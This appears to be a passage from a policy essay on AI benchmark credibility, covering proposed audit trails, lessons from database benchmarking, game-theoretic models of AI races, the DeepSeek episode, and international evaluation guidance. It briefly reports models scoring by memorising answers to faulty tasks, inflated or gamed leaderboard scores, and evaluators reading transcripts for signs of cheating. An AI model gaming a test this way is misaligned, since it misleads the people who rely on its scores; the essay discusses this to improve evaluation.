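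Timing is a harder problem. The fairest comparison would give all models the same secret test on the same day and never reuse the questions. But a developer that released a model the next day would have to wait for another exam, and the organisers would need a constant supply of good new questions. The prototype prioritises immediate scoring, so a new model may have been exposed to some questions that its developer's earlier models answered. It also sends questions to models through their developers' own services, which is less secure than a sealed room. PeerBench is too new to have a record like the database council's, so nobody yet knows how well its deposits and reputations would withstand a developer with millions of dollars at stake.

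### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would require no new exam system. Whoever publishes a score would also have to report how people had checked the benchmark, which tasks they had removed, what unstated requirements the grading tests contained, what they had done to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remained. They would also publish a separate score for any part of the benchmark that was cleaner than the rest.

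The separate score could correct some misleading rankings. In the earlier example based on SWE-bench Verified, a model that had memorised answers to faulty tasks narrowly beat a perfect programmer. On the 418 sound tasks alone, the model would score 93.3% and the programmer 100%. Comparing scores on different groups of tasks can also reveal contamination. Ganhotra cites research on two older coding tests in which models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%.

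An audit trail takes a lot of work to produce. If six engineers reviewed each task, as in OpenAI's audit, all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take 3,000 reviews. Benchmark makers could share the results so that each developer would not have to repeat the work, but OpenAI has kept its task-by-task verdicts private.

Disclosure alone may also change little, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's footnotes about memorisation showed. The database council had a similar problem in 1990. Companies published full reports and rivals found faults in them, but nobody had the power to withdraw a result. An audit trail would give critics better evidence, but someone would still have to act on it.

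### What AI could borrow from the database industry

Database vendors paid for the auditing of their own tests. Shanley writes that companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, running TPC tests. They had good reason to protect that investment, because one company's false claims made customers doubt everyone's. AI developers have a similar interest in credible scores and far more money, so cost alone would not prevent them from funding auditors.

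Buyers also put pressure on database vendors. DebitCredit grew out of a large bank's request in the early 1970s for a system that could handle 100 transactions per second, with 95% of them completed in under a second. DeWitt and Levine say a faster result on one company's hardware drove customers to buy that hardware. AI buyers mostly use scores to make a shortlist and then run their own trials, so a developer that refused an audit might lose little business. Large customers, including governments, could change this by accepting only audited scores for their shortlists.

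The database council, SPEC and MLPerf also have power because they control the use of their names. A company that breaks SPEC's rules may not present its figure as an official SPEC result, and the licence terms bind everyone who runs the test. Many AI benchmarks are public files that any developer can download and run in its own way before advertising its score. The owner of a new benchmark could instead license the name only to developers who accept audits, use a stated harness and report all their attempts.

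Auditing AI models would be harder than auditing databases, because deciding what counts as success on a test of reasoning or safety takes more judgement than timing an exactly defined transaction. Auditors would also need to search developers' secret training data for test questions. MLPerf's auditors already sign confidentiality agreements before they inspect a company's system, so the same arrangement might work for training data, although the search could still miss reworded questions.

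The biggest obstacle may be how quickly AI benchmarks become obsolete. The database council introduced compulsory audits five years after its founding, and TPC-A stayed in use long enough to benefit from them. SPEC kept its previous set of processor tests for nine years. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in less than five months. If new rules had to be negotiated for each AI benchmark, most benchmarks would be obsolete before the rules took effect. AI would need a permanent body whose auditors, penalties and procedure for challenges applied to every test it adopted.

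## Whether knowing who is ahead calms rivalry between companies and states

Reliable audits would let AI developers and governments see more accurately who is ahead. The boldest claim for shared benchmarks is that this knowledge would also make them more careful, because a company that can see its rivals' real position need not assume the worst. Researchers have studied a version of this claim using mathematical models of technology races. They find that better information can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth.

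### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) imagine two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon. Each state has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally.

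The better performer is more likely to win, but luck also matters. If a state's performance is better than its rival's by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m = 1 and a 98% chance when m = 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early on, when nobody knows which line of research will work, and high when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one.

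A state gets 1 if it wins, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η is the level of enmity between them. For bitter enemies with η = 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.1.

Take two such enemies with equal capability, both choosing full safety. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so the race is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 to each. If one of them lowers its safety to 0.8, it gains a lead of 0.2. When m = 1, the race is then worth

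0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.1 ≈ 0.485

to that state, so cutting safety was a mistake. When m = 20, it is worth

0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.79

and cutting safety pays. But the rival has the same temptation. If both lower their safety to 0.8, each is back to a 50% chance of winning, and the race is worth only 0.44 to each.

### Close rivals and distant ones

An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, published in 2016 as "Racing to the Precipice", leaves out luck, so the best performer always wins. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), they compared developers who know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same comparison and show that, when capabilities are public, their results match the earlier model's as m approaches infinity. The effect of information is easiest to see in this extreme case.

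Suppose η = 0.9 and the rivals know each other's capabilities. If the leader would win with safety s, the laggard expects a value of only 0.1s. It would rather win with any safety level above 0.1s, and will cut its own safety that far to overtake. The leader stays ahead only if its own safety is no higher than

s = (gap in capability) / 0.9

so a gap of 0.9 or more allows full safety, while a gap of 0.09 brings a 90% chance of disaster.

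If each state knows only its own capability, it cannot respond to the gap. A capable state expects to be ahead of most possible rivals, so it can be careful, while a weak one takes more risk. In the same extreme case, a state with capability x chooses s = x/1.9. The table applies both formulas to capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the range used for the paper's main graph.

| Capabilities of the two states | Chance of disaster if both capabilities are public | Chance of disaster if each state knows only its own |
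|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.4 | 100% | 26% |
| 1.4 and 0.3 | 0% | 26% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 49% | 49% |

Knowing who is ahead removes the danger when one rival is far ahead, but makes a race between equals disastrous. In this example, the two effects almost exactly cancel out on average.

When luck plays a larger part in who wins, a small lead matters less and the race becomes safer, especially if rivals know who is ahead. Close rivals who can see each other's positions cut safety when a tiny lead would decide the race, and stop when it no longer would. When positions are secret, much of the danger comes from weak states that believe they are behind, and a larger role for luck gives them less reason to change. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of who is ahead makes the race safer when m, which measures how much a lead counts relative to luck, is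 below 6, and riskier when it is above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge is riskier when enmity is high. In the later model, this holds only for highly decisive races. That model also complicates the case for more measurement. In it, states that do not know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them.

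The model probably fits rival states better than rival companies. A company that comes second can still sell its product, which corresponds to a low η. With η = 0.3, a gap of 0.3 is enough for full safety even in the extreme case. But the basic model assumes that only the winner uses the technology, while many AI companies release models. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser's safety also mattered, the risk rose whatever the rivals knew, because each state bore the full burden of its own caution but received only part of the benefit.

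### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. But the real numbers were secret, and the US Air Force feared that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In response, the United States rapidly built up its own forces. By 1961, when it learned the real numbers, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

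The Sputnik satellite launch, also in October 1957, was public, and nobody could dismiss it as a boast. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he changed course after Sputnik, and the first American satellite went up four months later. In the model's terms, the two countries raced harder because they had discovered that they were close.

These cases show how the mechanisms might work, but they are weak evidence that the model is right, since its makers chose them and many other things were happening at the time. The end of the missile story even counts against the idea that information calms rivalry. The Americans knew by 1961 that they were ten times ahead, yet by 1965 they had more than 1,000 missiles. Learning that they were winning hardly made them relax, although building more weapons does not necessarily mean cutting safety.

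In a laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. If companies behave the same way, a leaderboard might reassure the developer at the top while encouraging everyone below it to take risks.

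### From true capability to a benchmark score

Neither race model includes benchmarks. When capabilities are public in these models, rivals know each other's true capabilities, and nobody can game that information. A gap of 0.2 in the model is a difference in capability minus safety, so it can't be converted into leaderboard points.

Extending the extreme case shows what a gamed score might do. If the true gap is 0.9, with η = 0.9 as before, a leader who knows this chooses full safety. If the laggard inflates its score until the gap looks like 0.45, and the leader believes it, the leader lowers its safety to 0.5. This creates a 50% chance of disaster, even though the true gap has not changed. A developer that games a test to impress investors could frighten its competitors in the same way, just as Khrushchev's boasts frightened the Americans.

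A leader might also inflate its scores to exaggerate its lead and make rivals give up, which would make the race safer for as long as they believed it. But rivals who know that scores are often inflated may ignore them altogether, and then each side again knows only its own strength.

Even an honest leaderboard can be out of date, because developers test and use new models internally before release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI firms that can observe each other's internal capabilities only after a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace, since neither can be sure the other is holding back. Public benchmarks of released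 models do little about this, but a trusted outsider could help by testing internal models.

### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025, benchmark results showed that rivals were close. On January 20, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose reported scores in mathematics and coding were similar to those of OpenAI's o1. On January 27, shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%, wiping nearly $600 billion from its market value in one day.

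The scores cannot have been the whole cause, because investors had been able to read them for a week. DeepSeek had also reported a very low cost for training an earlier model, which made people wonder whether AI developers would need as many expensive chips as they had planned to buy. Its chatbot was free and rapidly becoming popular in the United States, and anyone could download the model. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) cites a New York Times article from that week that compared the chatbot with American ones, said that DeepSeek had used fewer advanced chips, and concluded that American export controls had limits.

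Still, the scores probably mattered. A cheap model would not have alarmed Nvidia's investors if it had performed badly, and benchmarks were the quickest evidence that it performed well. Nobody can say how much of the fall the scores caused, because news of the model's cost, popularity and performance reached investors at the same time.

The episode also shows why knowing more about AI models need not calm the industry. People became more certain that a Chinese company could compete with American ones, but less certain about future demand for chips. On the day of the fall, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 and said that his company would bring some releases forward. This fits the race models, which predict that rivals will speed up when they learn that they are close. It does not prove that OpenAI cut its safety testing, and a company may move up a release simply because the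 product is ready.

### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have made some progress on measuring AI together, mostly by agreeing on how to run tests. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. When they met in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped "safety", as the American institute had done that June when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

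*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists what the members agreed in San Diego. Evaluators should state what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report their uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. The members had not settled how much information evaluators should share, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model.

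The network has also run joint tests. In one, members tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, for problems such as fraud, weak cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, says the main aim was improving testing methods, "not ranking models". The members wanted to check how an agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself. The department's list of participants does not include the United States.

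In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for independent evaluators who use existing tests. Much of it addresses problems that have made AI scores hard to compare. For example, it advises evaluators to grade every model's answers by the same rules, but allows them to vary the prompts to find the best each model can do. It also advises them to record the settings they tried and rejected, disable internet access where a task does not need it, and read transcripts for signs of cheating.

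The document also tells evaluators not to tune their prompts on the questions that produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, they should use 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keep 20–30% for the score. On a 500-task benchmark, that could leave 125 tasks. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error would be

√(0.8 × 0.2/125) ≈ 3.6 points

or twice the 1.8 points for the full set. The result would be fairer but less able to separate two close rivals, unless the evaluator had a larger test.

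The document leaves out some of the hardest questions. It does not cover how to interpret results, although officials would need to interpret them before judging whether a rival's lead was large or dangerous. It also omits tests of how easily users can get around a model's safeguards and tests of how models tend to behave. It excludes most tests of agents, even though developers now compete on agents' ability to write software and operate computers. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans to give agents particular attention next.

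### American drafts and European requirements

The network's guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. They go further than the network's document on analysis and reporting. Princeton researchers urged NIST to treat reliability as a goal in its own right, arguing that accuracy alone is not enough. In July the network's document still linked to the draft, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

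NIST has moved on to other kinds of test. In November 2026 its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* announced a separate draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on measuring how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task. The draft is open for comment until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The News International reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use this term for AI. CAISI has accordingly become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

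NIST has also announced a voluntary programme that will test models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST warned against overinterpreting the early results, because the programme will begin with few datasets and tasks.

The European Union has gone further by setting standards for tests in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects the model's ability rather than a flaw in the test. External validity means the result holds outside the test, and reproducibility means someone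 else can obtain the same result. A SWE-bench Verified score that relied on memorised answers would fail on at least internal validity. But the requirements concern the quality of evidence, so two developers could meet them with different tests, and officials still could not say which was ahead.

### Who is missing, and whose tests these are

China does not belong to the network. This matters more than any gap in the guidance, because the rivalry that most worries governments is between China and the United States. An agreement among ten friendly governments may help their own companies and regulators, but Chinese and American officials cannot use it to compare their countries' progress on terms both accept. India and other large countries are also outside the network, although it planned to meet at India's AI summit in 2026.

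The American government has also described the network partly as a way to compete. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The ARC Prize Foundation has called benchmarks "diplomatic levers" and warned that a benchmarking system led by China could disadvantage American firms. Such statements give Chinese officials little reason to regard American tests as neutral.

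In *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, an opinion article for an Indian think tank, Deshmukh (2026) objects that American tests are becoming everyone's default. Western tests of fairness, for instance, may miss Indian stereotypes about caste and religion. Deshmukh calls for "evaluation sovereignty", meaning that each country should be able to design and check tests that suit its own languages, laws and risks.

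The network's guidance gives this charge some support, since it repeatedly refers readers to NIST's draft. But it also recommends Inspect, a British software package for running tests, and Moonshot, a Singaporean one, so the Americans are not writing all the rules. Countries could also use shared methods with their own questions. Kenya and Japan, for example, might grade answers and report errors in the same way but test different knowledge. Their results would be more useful at home but would no longer produce a single ranking.

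Abdu and Jacobs make a more basic objection, which would apply even if every country had a seat. Politicians and companies often talk about AI evaluations as if they were technical standards, like those for medical devices or food safety. People trust such standards partly because experts and affected groups have debated and agreed on them. In other fields, evaluators check products against a standard that has already been agreed. In AI, a company can publish a test without consulting anyone, and others may start treating a good score as proof of safety.

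Abdu and Jacobs argue that this moves power from experts in fields such as privacy, civil rights and consumer protection to the companies that build AI. As one example, they cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told the US Senate that the science of testing AI was much less developed than the science of testing cars and aeroplanes, and asked for money to improve it. They read his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation and putting industry's experts at the centre.

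Amodei was right that the testing was immature, whatever the political use of his description, as the broken tasks in later coding benchmarks show. A formal process does not keep industry from dominating, and Abdu and Jacobs themselves note that private companies have shaped many traditional standards. They argue more convincingly that measurement alone cannot settle which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. They want the public and experts in the relevant harms to help decide those questions before anyone chooses a test.

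### Agreeing on method before limits

The network's members might reply that a shared method has to come first. UK AISI argues that agreement among expert institutes should make their results easier to compare. Governments can agree to report uncertainty or keep full records without giving up any advantage, whereas a limit on what models may do would require the leader to give something up.

A limit is also hard to enforce without an agreed testing method. Suppose two governments require extra security for any model that solves more than 60% of the tasks on a hacking test. One allows a single attempt at each task, while the other allows five independent attempts and counts any success. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task per attempt would score about 30% under the first method and escape the rule, but about 83% under the second and be subject to it. Each government could accuse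 the other of cheating even though both had followed the text.

Measurement has a different role under an agreement than in the race models, where rivals learn each other's capability and then act alone. Under an agreement, each can promise to hold back for as long as tests show that the other is doing so. Emery-Xu and colleagues did not model such agreements, but they suggest that information could then help states respond to each other's behaviour. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that two countries might favour a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each would still need a way to check that the other had stopped.

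Companies could make similar promises, and leading American developers signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026. But rivals that agree to slow down or delay products may break antitrust law.

Technical work may also replace harder decisions. Governments could spend years improving their methods while models pass the point at which a limit would have mattered. If AI development is already highly decisive, better measurements could make close rivals less careful unless they also agree to hold back. For now, the US government measures Chinese progress on its own. NIST has evaluated several of DeepSeek's models, and CAISI based its estimate that American models lead by eight months on its own tests, which China did not help design or check.
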